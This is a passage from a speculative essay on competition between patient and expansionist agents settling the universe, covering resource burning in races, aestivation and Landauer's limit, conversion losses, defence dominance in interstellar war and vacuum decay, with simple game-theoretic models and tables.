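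Once everyone's probes travel at the same top speed, having more resources no longer makes a group's probes faster. Sandberg identifies two situations in which a group might still sensibly use up almost any amount of resources.

Rivals can burn resources on redundancy, which means launching extra probes because some will be destroyed in flight. If a probe will meet *h* fatal obstacles on average, a group needs to launch about e^*h* probes for one to arrive. That is 3 probes if *h* is 1, about 150 if it is 5 and nearly 500 million if it is 20. Because the number rises so steeply, Sandberg thinks redundancy will usually take either a small amount of resources or an overwhelming one. An expander willing to launch 500 million probes for each success would reach places that nobody else thought worth the effort. But a patient agent could often avoid launching so many by splitting the journey into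 two stages. With an average of 10 fatal obstacles on each, it would need only about 22,000 probes per stage.

The other is gambling. When neither side can go faster, either might still arrive first by luck or because its rival's probe fails on the way. Each extra probe adds another chance of arriving first, so the side that sends more probes wins more often.

Sandberg concludes that racers would spend very little on speed compared with the territory they could reach, and that his report does not support the view that large-scale settlement wastes significant resources. He still sees a risk of major waste if the ground rules are bad at the start, because groups that have spread far apart can't enforce agreements. He also cites an estimate that groups could reduce what they achieve by a factor of 10³⁰ if they use resources too early instead of waiting for the universe to cool.

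### A dispute about the size of the loss

A recent post by Wei Dai, a computer scientist whom Hanson thanked for comments in 1998, started an online exchange in which Hanson's paper came up again. Wei Dai was puzzled that so many people in AI safety rely on Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, since settling space looks more like a tragedy of the commons than a contest over a fixed total.

In Wei Dai's first example, the threat of destruction is enough to decide a game between two players, A and B. They take turns, and each can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing the button gives that player a 60 per cent chance of winning, with a 40 per cent chance that both lose. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning. B gets 3 points for winning and nothing otherwise. A also gets 3 points for winning, but gets 2 if B wins, because A cares about more than its own victory.

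If A passes, B will press the button, because pressing gives B 1.8 points on average and passing gives 1.5. A then expects 1.2 points. Pressing first would give A 1.8, but surrendering gives 2, so A surrenders. Nobody presses the button, and B wins because it is more willing to risk ruin. In a race for galaxies, an expander might gain territory in the same way from a rival that strongly wanted to keep them from being burned.

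The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that rivals probably can't gain a larger share of the universe by burning more. He had not looked into it closely, but understood that a very small fraction of resources is enough to send vast numbers of probes at nearly top speed. Wei Dai answered with an AI-written argument that the energy a probe needs rises without limit as it nears the speed of light, so racers would have to burn almost everything. Another participant objected that the argument included no quantities, and that at some point adding another nine to the speed (going from 99.9% to 99.99% of light speed, for example) can't bring a meaningful advantage. It also takes time to turn captured matter into speed, and by then the frontier may be far away.

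Wei Dai accepted that the speed argument wasn't conclusive and offered others. Rivals could burn resources on more colony ships and on warships to escort them. If ships can't cross the whole universe in one flight, colonies in the middle will keep finding new targets within range. Small black holes, which turn matter into radiation, might let a colony use up a star quickly instead of waiting for its light.

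Ord used to think Hanson was probably right that uncoordinated settlers would squander most of the galaxy's resources, but after studying the question now puts the chance at about 30 per cent. One reason is that Hanson never tries to estimate the fraction lost. Racers who used most of the starlight emitted during the race would fit Hanson's description, yet might destroy less than a millionth of the galaxy's resources. The Sun, for example, gives off about 7 billionths of the energy in its mass in the 100,000 years that light takes to cross the Milky Way.

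Ord also cites the poor returns on extra speed, the shielding that high speeds require and the difficulty of using up a star quickly. Settlers can probably reach every star in the galaxy in one or two flights, which would leave little time for locust-like habits to evolve. Ord thinks this last point is somewhat weaker for settlement between galaxies, the case that matters most for a patient agent. The 30 per cent figure is a personal judgement, and Ord stresses that nobody yet has a strong argument either way.

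In a more alarming scenario, probes gather matter from the space around them without stopping. To use the matter, a probe has to bring it up to its own speed by pushing other matter backwards. Those who come later find less matter, and what is left is moving the wrong way. A civilisation travelling this way might turn much of the universe into exhaust. It is doubtful whether the method would win a race, because picking up matter slows a probe down. A probe moving at 99.9 per cent of light speed would lose its advantage over one flying straight at 99 per cent if its route were only 1 per cent longer. The probes would also be collecting mostly thin gas that may be impossible to gather in any other way, so a patient agent might lose little.

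### A contest for one galaxy

Wei Dai used a simple model to show how rivals could burn a large share of what they own. Two players each hold half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns some of its half, and they divide the new galaxy in proportion to what they burned. If A burns *a* and B burns *b*, A ends up with

0.5 − *a* + *a*/(*a* + *b*).

A should keep burning until the last bit it burns wins exactly as much as it destroys, which happens when *b*/(*a* + *b*)² = 1. B is in the same position, so *a* = *b* = 0.25. Each player burns half its holdings, gets half of the new galaxy and finishes with 0.75. If they had agreed to split the new galaxy without burning anything, each would have finished with 1.

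If B is instead a pure expander that burns its whole 0.5, a case that goes beyond Wei Dai's model, the patient agent does best by burning about 0.21. It then wins 29 per cent of the new galaxy and finishes with about 0.59, while the expander wins the other 71 per cent. The patient agent would finish with only 0.5 if it matched the expander by burning everything, or if it burned nothing and let the expander have the whole new galaxy.

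The expander finishes with more than the patient agent but less than the 0.75 it could have had by burning only half. Its recklessness has benefited it only if it values the burning itself, and an agent with that value has no reason to accept a treaty against burning.

The model assumes that a player's chance of winning equals its share of everything the players burn, as if it were buying lottery tickets. This fits Sandberg's gamblers well, because if every probe is equally likely to arrive first, a player with 70 per cent of the probes wins 70 per cent of the time. The assumption fits a race decided by speed much less well, because burning more hardly speeds up a probe that is already near the speed of light.

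An exponent can represent the difference. Suppose the players divide the new galaxy in proportion to *a*^*r* and *b*^*r*. With *r* at 1, this is Wei Dai's model. As *r* falls towards zero, burning has less effect on each player's share. If both players want to end up with as much as possible, each burns *r*/4, which is 0.025 at *r* = 0.1, compared with 0.25 at *r* = 1. Against an expander that burned all of its 0.5, the patient agent would burn about 0.024 at *r* = 0.1 and still win 42 per cent of the new galaxy. It would finish with 0.90, and the expander with 0.58.

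The participants in the exchange in effect disagreed about *r*. Wei Dai's arguments about extra ships and escorts suggest it is close to 1, while Greenblatt and Ord think burning soon stops helping. It could also be above 1 if slight differences in speed decide the outcome and probes are still far below their top speed. At *r* = 2, even two patient agents would burn all they had. A single race could pass through all these cases, with *r* high while engines are improving and low once everyone has reached the limit.

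Time also limits how much a gambler can burn. Suppose luck makes arrival times vary by about 30 years, as in the earlier example of a journey with a thousand stops. A probe that launches a century after its rivals then has very little chance of arriving first, so a colony benefits only from the resources it can use within a few decades of landing. The Sun radiates about 2 trillionths of its mass-energy in 30 years. Unless colonists can take stars apart or feed them to black holes within decades, they will leave nearly all of each star behind, even if they want to burn it.

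### Why burning fades near saturation

Shulman's reply to the worry about burning resources depends on how much territory is still unclaimed. Colonists behind the frontier might take a solar system apart to build rockets with only one chance in 10 trillion of catching up. They might dismantle clusters of galaxies to make telescopes and send advice that briefly speeds up the frontier by a trillionth. Locusts would do such things whenever they could. Shulman thinks the Eudaimonians would also do some of them at first, because they would end up with more resources for happy lives.

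In the rocket example, if success would win all 10²² stars in the affectable universe, a one-in-10-trillion chance of success is worth a billion stars, far more than the single solar system given up for it. When only one galaxy of 100 billion stars remains, the same chance is worth a hundredth of a star. The expected gain matches the sacrifice when 10 trillion stars, or about 100 galaxies, remain. Real prizes would be smaller than the whole universe, so a patient agent would stop making such sacrifices earlier than this calculation suggests.

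Wei Dai's model gives the same pattern if the prize can be larger or smaller than one galaxy. Here *r* is 1 again, and the patient agent faces an expander that burns all of its 0.5.

| Unclaimed territory ahead, in galaxies | What the patient agent should burn, out of 0.5 | Its share of the new territory | What it finishes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 29% | 0.59 |
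| 0.5 or less | 0 | 0% | 0.5 |

The patient agent does best to burn as much as the expander while at least two galaxies lie ahead. When fewer remain, it should burn less than the expander, and once the prize is no larger than the amount the expander is burning, it should burn nothing. The expander then takes the last of the unclaimed territory, but the patient agent loses little, because the prize is worth no more than what the expander burned.

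The rule is much less reassuring early in the race, when billions of galaxies lie ahead and a patient agent should burn whatever resources improve its position, just as the expander does. Shulman's argument therefore applies to the galaxies that agents reach last, and how many there are depends on the length of each flight. A settlement within one flight of the horizon has no new territory to launch towards, so a patient agent has no reason to burn anything there. About 17 per cent of the affectable universe is within one flight of the horizon if flights are a billion light years long, and 66 per cent is if they are 5 billion. If every probe comes straight from home, everything except home falls in this group.

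A lineage that moves in steps of 5 million light years would have nowhere further to go from less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the places it settled. For one that moves from star to star, the share is about 2 billionths. If burning resources gave such a lineage a real advantage, the approach of saturation would preserve almost none of them, and the patient agent's prospects would depend on whether Hanson was right about the trunks.

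## What is lost when resources are converted into what an agent values?

A patient agent that reaches saturation with most of its matter unburned still has to turn that matter into something it values. Four things can reduce how much value it gets. It has to convert machines built for expansion or defence to other uses. Energy leaks away while it waits. Some resources are too far from where it needs them. Some goods can no longer be obtained by the time it reaches saturation.

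How much is lost depends on the agent's goal. Every agent has to rebuild its equipment, but this takes very little of what it owns. Energy that leaks away is mostly a problem for agents that can use only starlight. An agent that wants to build one enormous thing can lose nearly everything because of distance, while distance makes no difference to an agent that wants as many happy lives as possible, wherever they are. Deadlines matter only to agents that want things that must be produced by a certain time.

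### Rebuilding the equipment

At saturation, a settled galaxy may be full of launchers, engine factories and weapons. The matter in them is still there, so the agent loses only the energy needed to break them up and make something else. Sandberg gives the energy that holds diamond together as 66 million joules per kilogram, which is probably near the limit for anything made of molecules. Converting a kilogram of matter entirely into energy releases about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so breaking every chemical bond in a machine takes less than a billionth of the energy in its mass. If the agent gets its energy from starlight instead, breaking up a kilogram of machinery takes about a millionth of the light that a star gives off over its lifetime per kilogram of its mass.

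Real demolition would be far less efficient, but even a thousandfold drop in efficiency would hardly matter. Some equipment, such as computers and power plants, would need little rebuilding. An agent that fears attack after saturation may have to keep its weapons, and it can't use their matter for anything else until the danger has passed.

The loss is permanent if the agent has dropped matter into black holes for power. A paperclip maximiser can't make paperclips out of a black hole, though an agent that wants energy may still be able to extract some from it.

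### Energy that leaks away

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) calculate in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a typical star turns about 0.07 per cent of its mass into light over its life. Ord gives 5.7 per cent as the share of mass that black holes can convert into energy, so an agent that used black holes from the start would get the energy in 57 kilograms of matter from each tonne of star. If it waited until every star had burned out, it would still get the energy in 56.96 kilograms.

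An agent that could use only starlight would get about 0.7 kilograms' worth if it caught all the light from the beginning, and nothing if it waited for the stars to burn out. It could put collectors around the stars as soon as it arrived, but would then need to store the energy for tens of billions of years.

Waiting can also reduce the supply of matter. According to Sandberg and colleagues, about 2.5 per cent of the matter that forms stars ends up in black holes. Winds blow gas out of galaxies, though large galaxies probably lose less than 4 per cent this way. Colliding galaxies throw gas and stars into the space between them.

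Preventing such losses can be worse than accepting them, so an agent that wants building material should let galaxies collide. Steering a galaxy away from a collision would use up about 3.5 per cent of its mass even with a perfect engine. More than 95 per cent of a galaxy's mass is dark matter, so if only ordinary matter works as fuel, the manoeuvre would consume nearly all of the galaxy's ordinary matter.

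Waiting gives builders one advantage, a larger supply of heavier elements. Stars make these from hydrogen, and over about a trillion years the share of ordinary matter that is neither hydrogen nor helium rises to around 20 per cent.

### Does waiting raise the yield?

Many goals need computing, including the creation of happy lives if minds can run on computers. Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit is

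*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *T* is the temperature of the surroundings and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Today the background radiation that fills space is at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and the minimum is about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules. When the universe stops cooling, it will be about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules.

Ordinary computers erase information all the time. An AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. If it outputs 0, the inputs could have been any of three combinations, and the information about which one is lost. A computer can avoid this by saving every intermediate result, copying out the answer and then running backwards to its starting state. But it will still make errors, for example when a cosmic ray flips a bit, and correcting an error means erasing it. In Clearer Thinking's *Physical limits and the long-term future* (2024), Sandberg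 says error correction will probably use the most energy in the long run.

Sandberg and colleagues conclude that a civilisation could do up to 10³⁰ times as much computing if it saved its energy until the universe was cold. The mass of the Earth, used then, would power more computing than the whole observable universe would today. They suggest that we may see no aliens because early civilisations claimed their territory and went dormant. They call this dormancy aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers.

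The practical gain would be much smaller, because a computer's waste heat warms it. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilisation as large as a supercluster of galaxies, about 160 million light years in radius. If it used only one watt, its temperature would be about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ degrees above absolute zero, or 10¹⁹ times the universe's final temperature. Running more slowly would let it do more computing with the same energy, but running 10,000 times slower would let it do only 10 times as much. If matter decays after 10³³ years and the civilisation spreads its energy over that time, their figures imply that it could do about 360,000 times as much computing as it could at today's background temperature.

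### The objection to aestivation

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that a civilisation in a universe like ours has no reason to wait for the universe to cool. In their view, the scarce resource is negentropy, the gap between how disordered something is and how disordered it could become. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error, whatever the universe's temperature.

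The disagreement is about where a computer can put its disorder. Sandberg and colleagues assume that it must go into the background radiation, which takes less energy when the radiation is colder. Bennett and colleagues reply that it can go into other matter instead. Suppose an agent has a hot block and a cold block. It can run an engine on the heat that flows between them and use the engine to erase bits, pushing the disorder into the cold block. This works until the blocks reach the same temperature. By then the agent has erased

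(*S*ₘₐₓ − *S*) / ln 2

bits, where *S* is the blocks' entropy (the physicist's measure of disorder) at the start and *S*ₘₐₓ is the most they can have with the same energy. The background temperature doesn't appear in the formula. Hanson's post about the paper, Overcoming Bias' *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, says that using negentropy now carries no "penalty for early withdrawal".

Waiting would pay only after the civilisation had taken control of all the matter within reach and used up every difference in temperature inside it. The one thing left to exploit would be the contrast between its own warm matter and the cooling background. For matter at temperature *T*ᵣ with heat capacity *C* (the energy needed to warm it by one degree), Bennett and colleagues show that this contrast can erase

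(*C* / (*k* ln 2)) × (*T*ᵣ/*T* − 1 − ln(*T*ᵣ/*T*))

bits. Matter at room temperature would erase nearly 300 million times as many bits against a background at 10⁻⁸ degrees as against today's. An agent that used the contrast continuously as the universe cooled would get almost nothing after its first round, because each small drop in temperature yields an amount proportional to the square of the drop. Even at this stage, Bennett and colleagues think the agent could avoid waiting by enclosing some of the background radiation in insulated containers and using it as a second block.

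Sandberg confirmed to his critics that they had summarised the aestivation argument fairly, but he and his colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, defended Sandberg's side by arguing that real systems always leak, so an agent that erases bits in warm conditions loses the bonus for good. After an exchange about what "reversible" means in thermodynamics, the commenter admitted misunderstanding the objection. The commenter doubted aestivation for a different reason, which was that a dormant civilisation wastes starlight.

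The thermodynamics of the objection looks sound. Leaks weaken it in practice, but they also give a reason to use resources early, since a hot star next to cold space runs down whether or not anyone uses it. Bennett and colleagues leave out the size of atoms and the limits of insulation, which could change the answer in either direction. Even if the civilisation did have to expel heat, it might not have to wait for the background radiation to cool. Sandberg and colleagues mention that the largest black holes are already far colder than that radiation. One with a billion times the Sun's mass is at about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ kelvin, although it is unclear how quickly a computer could pass heat to it.

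If Bennett and colleagues are right, a patient agent's only reason to postpone conversion is to gain territory. Settlements far behind the frontier could start converting resources at once without reducing their yield. The cooling universe would still give every agent an extra reason to expand, because even lukewarm, inert matter is useful for building insulated containers.

Starting to compute late would do little harm. Hanson notes that the negentropy a computing step uses is roughly inversely proportional to the time allowed for it, so slower computers can complete more steps with the same amount. With fixed hardware and a fixed supply of negentropy, the total number of steps grows as the square root of the time available. An agent that spent the first thousandth of its time on growth would lose only about a two-thousandth of its computing.

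A limited goal would change things more. If an agent wanted only a certain amount of computing, and the gain from waiting were anywhere near 10³⁰, it could stay at home and meet its goal with a single solar system. It would hardly care who won the race. But Sandberg and colleagues warn that staying at home is risky if expansive civilisations are around.

### Resources in the wrong place

The Eudaimonians can make happy lives separately in every galaxy they reach. Their total is the sum over all the galaxies, even though the inhabitants of one will never hear from those of another. Some goals can't be summed this way, such as building the largest possible mind, running the longest possible chain of calculations, or creating a body of knowledge that everyone in the civilisation shares. An agent with one of these goals needs its resources together, or at least close enough to exchange messages.

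The easiest place for such a project is a cluster that gravity already holds together. Ord gives the example of the Virgo cluster, which has about 1,000 galaxies, and larger clusters exist. A thousand galaxies is one 20-millionth of the 20 billion in the affectable universe. The most anyone could bring together is the roughly 2 billion galaxies within half the affectable radius, the farthest anyone could travel and still return.

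Moving galaxies uses up much of what they contain. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilisation that sends out settlers at light speed, who then ship matter back against the expansion of space, using some of it as fuel. They calculate that with perfect engines, 7.7 per cent of the reachable mass would end up in one place, which is still about 2,700 times the mass of a large supercluster. This assumes that dark matter and thin gas can serve as fuel and cargo. If they can't, the amount collected falls about a hundredfold, and the settlers would lose yet more energy lifting matter out of the clusters' gravity.

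An agent that wants the answer to one vast calculation might leave the galaxies where they are, with each working on part of the problem and sending its result to the centre. Ord thinks this might achieve very little, since the galaxies would have to send their results before they lose contact, when the background will be only about 6,000 times colder than today. A single cluster could wait until the background was another billion times colder, and might then do as much computing as all the distant galaxies combined.

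That conclusion depends on the aestivation argument. If Bennett and colleagues are right that yield doesn't depend on the background temperature, distant galaxies could contribute about a million times as much as one cluster. So the dispute over Landauer's principle matters more to an agent with a joint project than to the Eudaimonians. The Eudaimonians can compute early or late without leaving home, but an agent with a joint project has to choose between using many galaxies and using a few once the universe is colder.

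Gathering resources together doesn't completely remove the problem of distance. A message would take 326 million years to cross Sandberg and colleagues' supercluster-sized civilisation. A project with many independent parts could continue while messages travelled, but a calculation that needed results from everywhere at each step would have to wait that long every time.

### Goods that saturation comes too late for

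An agent that waits until saturation will be too late to meet the needs of people alive today, and too late for some goods that depend on the young universe. Galaxies can exchange messages only before cosmic expansion separates them, so an agent that values friendship or debate between distant civilisations has to start before then. Stored pictures can show later minds what the early sky looked like, but an agent that wants minds to see it for themselves has to create them while it is still visible.

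Growth can also destroy what an agent values. Suppose an agent wants wild planets to stay as they are. It can't dismantle them for probes and rebuild them at saturation, because a rebuilt planet isn't wild. It could limit the damage by using only a few solar systems, since launching probes may take very little matter. But if the agent had to strip every planet in a galaxy to keep up with an expander, the galaxy would no longer contain any of the wild planets it wanted to preserve.

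### Multiplying the losses

The table compares two patient agents, each with the affectable universe to itself. One wants happy minds everywhere and the other wants a single joint project. Suppose each has a hundredth of its matter in equipment and fails to recover a tenth of that, so 99.9 per cent of its matter survives. Suppose also that a hundredth of what each values had to happen early and didn't. The energy figure for agents limited to starlight assumes that a tenth of all starlight is still to come when conversion starts.

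| Fraction left after each loss | Happy minds, any matter usable | Joint project, any matter usable | Happy minds, starlight only | Joint project, starlight only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Energy | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Place | 1 | 0.077 | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Deadlines | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| All four multiplied | 99% | 7.6% | 10% | 5 billionths |

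Poor technology harms the joint project in two ways. An agent that can use only starlight is short of energy, and because it has no engine for moving galaxies, it is also confined to a single cluster of 1,000 galaxies. The Eudaimonians lose most of their energy in that case too, but they can still use every galaxy.

### Whether the expander gains

A pure expander gains nothing when a patient agent loses value by converting its resources after saturation. Suppose each holds 50 of 100 galaxies when growth ends. The patient agent then has the use of about 49 galaxies if it keeps 99 per cent of their value, or about 4 if it keeps 7.6 per cent. The expander has 50 in both cases.

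An agent that expects to lose value in conversion may race differently, depending on where the loss falls. If it will lose the same proportion of everything it holds, its best strategy stays the same, because the value of every possible outcome shrinks by the same factor. If it expects to lose more from distant galaxies than from those near home, it should compete less hard for the distant ones. In Wei Dai's model, a patient agent's best response to an expander that burns everything is still to burn some matter for a share of the new galaxy. If conversion would halve that galaxy's value to the agent, its best response is to burn nothing, and the expander takes the whole galaxy.

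An agent pursuing a joint project is an extreme case, because it has no use for galaxies so distant that neither matter nor messages could return from them. It could let an expander take the outer seven-eighths of the affectable universe and lose nothing, provided the expander stayed there. The expander's share would rise a great deal, but only because its rival didn't want the territory.

The patient agent can lose galaxies it wants if it has to start conversion while rivals are still growing. A joint project can't wait for saturation, because the galaxies it needs are moving out of reach. If light-speed settlers reach a galaxy 4 billion light years from home, they have billions of years to start sending matter back. At 8 billion light years, they have to start much sooner, and the matter has to travel at very nearly light speed.

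Settlers can lose less by launching their next probes before they process matter at each stop. Suppose two civilisations start 10 light years apart and travel at close to light speed in flights of 5 million light years. If one spends an extra year at each stop preparing matter for the journey home before it launches its next probes, it is slower by one part in 5 million. In the earlier model of two spreading civilisations, its rival would confine it to a sphere about 25 million light years in radius. If it launches the probes first and prepares the matter afterwards, its frontier doesn't slow down. An agent that has to catch starlight early can likewise build its collectors after the probes have left.

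## Does competition continue after growth stops?

At saturation, a patient agent would like to disarm, because it can't use matter for happy lives or paperclips while that matter is part of a weapon. A pure expander has no reason to disarm, because it still wants to expand and only its neighbours' galaxies are left to take. The patient agent would lose its galaxies if it disarmed, but if it stays armed, it may have to keep everything it owns in weapons for as long as the expander exists and never use any of it for what it values.

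A critic commenting on Shulman's post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium argued that if settlers can't defend captured star systems efficiently, they will have to put all their resources into attack or defence just to survive. Selection would then continue after the universe was full. An agent that used a tenth of its matter for happiness would have a tenth less to fight with than an equal neighbour that used none, and each conquest would strengthen the conqueror for the next one. Agents that cared only about expansion would therefore still have an advantage.

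The objection is much weaker under defence dominance, a condition in which whoever reaches a resource first can hold it cheaply against attackers.

### Why attackers might lose

In his 2008 chapter on frontier life, Hanson assumed defence dominance without deriving it. He supposed that even a moderately developed colony needs far fewer resources to defend itself than an invader needs to build and send a force with a good chance of taking it. Invasion then isn't worthwhile even for very patient invaders, and the first settlers can hold a place indefinitely. Hanson claimed only that the chapter's assumptions have at least a 5 per cent chance of applying well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants. Under these assumptions, a colony also needs time to develop before it can defend itself, so the galaxies that agents claim last would be the easiest to take.

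The AI researcher Beren Millidge has tried to work out from known physics who would win a war between two neighbouring galaxies 2.5 million light years apart (described in Wiblin 2026). He assumes that each galaxy belongs to a civilisation that uses all its stars and has nothing useful left to invent. Millidge expects a well-prepared defender to win, even though the short distance favours the attacker.

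An attacker that coordinated the output of its whole galaxy could fire a laser of about 10³⁵ watts, enough to blow the Earth apart in roughly a thousandth of a second. The target would get no warning, because nothing travels faster than the beam. But the attacker has to aim using light that left the target 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam takes as long to get back. A habitat that changed its speed by one kilometre per second just after that light left could be anywhere within about 17 light years of its expected position when the beam arrives. A beam wide enough to cover that area would deliver about one watt per square metre, roughly a thousandth of the strength of sunlight on Earth. Lasers could therefore destroy planets and power stations around stars, but not scattered habitats that keep changing course.

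Heavy projectiles moving at close to light speed can carry sensors and steer towards a moving target, but they arrive later than the light from their launch. The defender could have about 280,000 years of warning if the projectile travels at 90 per cent of light speed, about 13,000 years at a Lorentz factor of 10, and about 125 years at a Lorentz factor of 100. The defender could then deflect the projectile instead of destroying it. A sideways push of one metre per second from a thousand light years away makes it miss by more than 30 million kilometres, unless it can steer back. Defenders could use lasers both to push projectiles off course and to blind their sensors, with far less energy than the launch took.

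An attacker that wants to occupy a galaxy has to send ships that can stop there. Millidge explains why this is hard in an extract in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026). The ships need braking fuel, which projectiles don't. A braking rocket also points its exhaust at the defenders, who could watch the fleet slow down for thousands of years. Braking with magnetic sails would produce a visible glow too. Any ships that survived would then have to fight defenders supplied by a whole galaxy's industry, with their own supplies millions of light years behind them.

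Millidge's defender has prepared for these attacks. It has taken hydrogen out of its stars to fuel billions of moving habitats, so attacking it would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog". It has also placed sensors far outside the galaxy, laid dust in the path of projectiles and hidden weapons to retaliate with, and it hunts down any self-copying machines that get through. A patient agent would have to keep up many of these preparations after saturation, when it would rather convert its resources.

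### How much a defender has left

A commenter on Wiblin's video asked what would happen if an attacker sent more weapons than the defender could stop. In a simple model, the answer depends on how much the defender must spend to match the attacker. Suppose the patient agent has to spend *k* units of resources on defence for every unit the expander spends on attack. Each side holds half the galaxies, and the expander puts everything it has into the attack. If *k* is 0.1, the patient agent spends a tenth of its half on defence and has 90 per cent left to convert. If *k* is 1, it spends its whole half on defence and has nothing left to convert.

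The result also depends on how much each side holds when growth stops. A patient agent with a share *s* of all resources keeps the fraction

1 − *k*(1 − *s*)/*s*

of what it owns. If this is below zero, the expander can overrun it.

| Patient agent's share at saturation | Left if *k* = 0.01 | Left if *k* = 0.1 | Left if *k* = 0.2 | Left if *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 90% | 80% | Nothing |
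| 20% | 96% | 60% | 20% | Overrun |
| 10% | 91% | 10% | Overrun | Overrun |
| 1% | 1% | Overrun | Overrun | Overrun |

An expander's lead in territory is therefore more dangerous than it looks at saturation. With *k* at 0.1, a patient agent can defend its territory using fairly few resources if it holds half the galaxies, but can't defend itself at all if it holds less than about 9 per cent. Nobody seems to have derived *k* from physics. One guess for a war between two star systems is 0.2, or perhaps as little as 0.05.

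Finite matter limits how much defence a patient agent can need. The expander can use its resources only once, so the patient agent never has to use more than *k* times what the expander owns for defence. If the expander waits instead of attacking, the patient agent has to keep that much in reserve, but it can convert the rest.

An expander could try to get around this limit by concentrating its forces on one galaxy at a time, since galaxies are too far apart to help one another at short notice. With *k* at 0.1, it could take a galaxy this way, but only by using up the resources of more than ten. If it started with the same resources as the patient agent, it would run out after taking about a tenth of the patient agent's galaxies.

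This calculation assumes that every galaxy can use all its resources for defence when attacked. A galaxy that had put 99 per cent of its resources into happy lives, and couldn't convert them into weapons, would fall to an attacker with only a tenth of a galaxy's resources. The patient agent's safety would then depend on how much warning it got. A warning of 280,000 years might give it time to rearm a galaxy, but 125 years may not be enough.

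The model also leaves out the efficiency an agent loses by making itself hard to hit. Wiblin notes that scattered habitats use energy somewhat less efficiently than collectors arranged around stars. If the most efficient structures are also the easiest targets, a patient agent may never be able to build them. This would be a worse problem for an agent that wanted one enormous mind than for the Eudaimonians, who could spread happy lives over billions of moving habitats.

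### How confident should anyone be?

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimated an approximately 80 per cent chance that defence dominates. The commenter argued that things in space are far apart and hard to reach quickly, so whoever reaches a resource first can defend it using only a small fraction of that resource, unless an attacker uses far more. The commenter concluded that letting locust-like agents compete freely might lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value.

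That figure leaves out the resources used for defence when defence dominates. If the patient agent held half the galaxies, kept 90 per cent of its resources when defence dominated and lost everything when it didn't, its expected loss would be 28 per cent of its resources. The 80 per cent probability that defence dominates is a personal judgement unsupported by any calculation.

Carlsmith is sceptical that anyone can know whether space warfare favours defence, and is repeatedly surprised by how confident people are that it does. In the Forethought essay on lasting influence, the philosopher William MacAskill notes that defensive advantages have always been temporary. Castles and trenches worked until attackers found ways to overcome them. But MacAskill thinks advanced technology could make a defensive advantage permanent, particularly between star systems, because there would eventually be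 no new weapons left to invent. Millidge also assumes a lasting defensive advantage once both sides have reached the limits of technology. A patient agent that disarmed before then would risk being attacked with weapons its rivals had yet to invent.

If defence is only slightly easier than attack, the result could be worse than if either were much easier than the other. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) modelled two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are then enough to deter an attack. As attack becomes easier, their welfare falls, then partly recovers. It isn't clear that the recovery would carry over to a war with a pure expander, which doesn't mind how much it spends on weapons.

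### Attackers who don't want the resources

Sandberg assumes that claimed resources are safe because a civilisation that can turn matter into energy could destroy its own galaxy before an invader captured it, even if it were losing the war. Faced with this scorched-earth defence, the invader would spend resources on the war and gain none. Sandberg allows an exception for invaders with "goals other than resources".

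Whether a pure expander falls under this exception depends on what it counts as expansion. If it wants to control as much matter as possible, a burnt galaxy is worth nothing to it, and the threat should work. If it wants to occupy as much space as possible, a burnt galaxy may do just as well as an intact one. Carlsmith's locusts want to use up resources as fast as possible, so the threat might give them a reason to attack, since the defender would then burn the galaxy for them.

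Hanson's argument that invasion uses more resources than it gains has a similar weakness. Such a loss would deter an ordinary invader, which has better uses for its resources. But at saturation, an expander that cares only about occupying space has no other use for its resources, so it would use up ten galaxies' worth of matter to occupy one more. The resources needed for conquest therefore limit how much it can take, as in the model above, but don't stop it from attacking.

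Wiblin makes an exception for attackers who value destruction for its own sake, though a war on that scale would be visible across the universe and might lead others to fight them. If such an attacker wanted something more specific, such as making the other civilisation stop a practice the attacker disliked, it could probably get this with fewer resources by bargaining.

A scorched-earth threat also has to be believable. An invader has good reason to believe it if the patient agent is going to lose the galaxy anyway, because destroying it is then no sacrifice. The patient agent could do better still by quickly spending the galaxy on its own goal. This would leave the invader with as little as burning it would, while producing some happy lives, with the number depending on the agent's technology. In 280,000 years, the Sun gives off only about 20 billionths of the energy in its mass, so an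 agent that relied on starlight could use almost none of the galaxy's energy in that time.

### Weapons that destroy without conquering

Hanson thought that weapons able to destroy a distant colony might require few resources even if conquest required too many. Such weapons don't give the attacker any resources, so the usual argument about defence dominance doesn't cover them, and an agent that is safe from conquest can still lose everything.

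The most extreme possibility is vacuum decay. Empty space may be only temporarily stable, and some disturbance might tip it into a different state. A bubble of the new state would then grow at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk pointed out that this might let an agent with very few resources destroy everything, unless someone could prevent it everywhere. In the same discussion, the person who gave the 80 per cent estimate gave a chance of around 40 per cent that agents in our universe could cause vacuum decay, based on what better-informed people had said.

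The danger grows with the number of independent owners, because it takes only one of them to cause vacuum decay, and an accident would be as deadly as an attack. If a billion separately governed star systems each had a one in a million chance of ever causing it, about a thousand of them would do so.

An expander that wanted to hold territory would not want to trigger vacuum decay, since it would lose its own territory too. One that valued using things up might want to. An agent that minded destruction less than its neighbours could also threaten to trigger it unless they gave up their galaxies, much as the more reckless player in Wei Dai's example wins without pressing the button.

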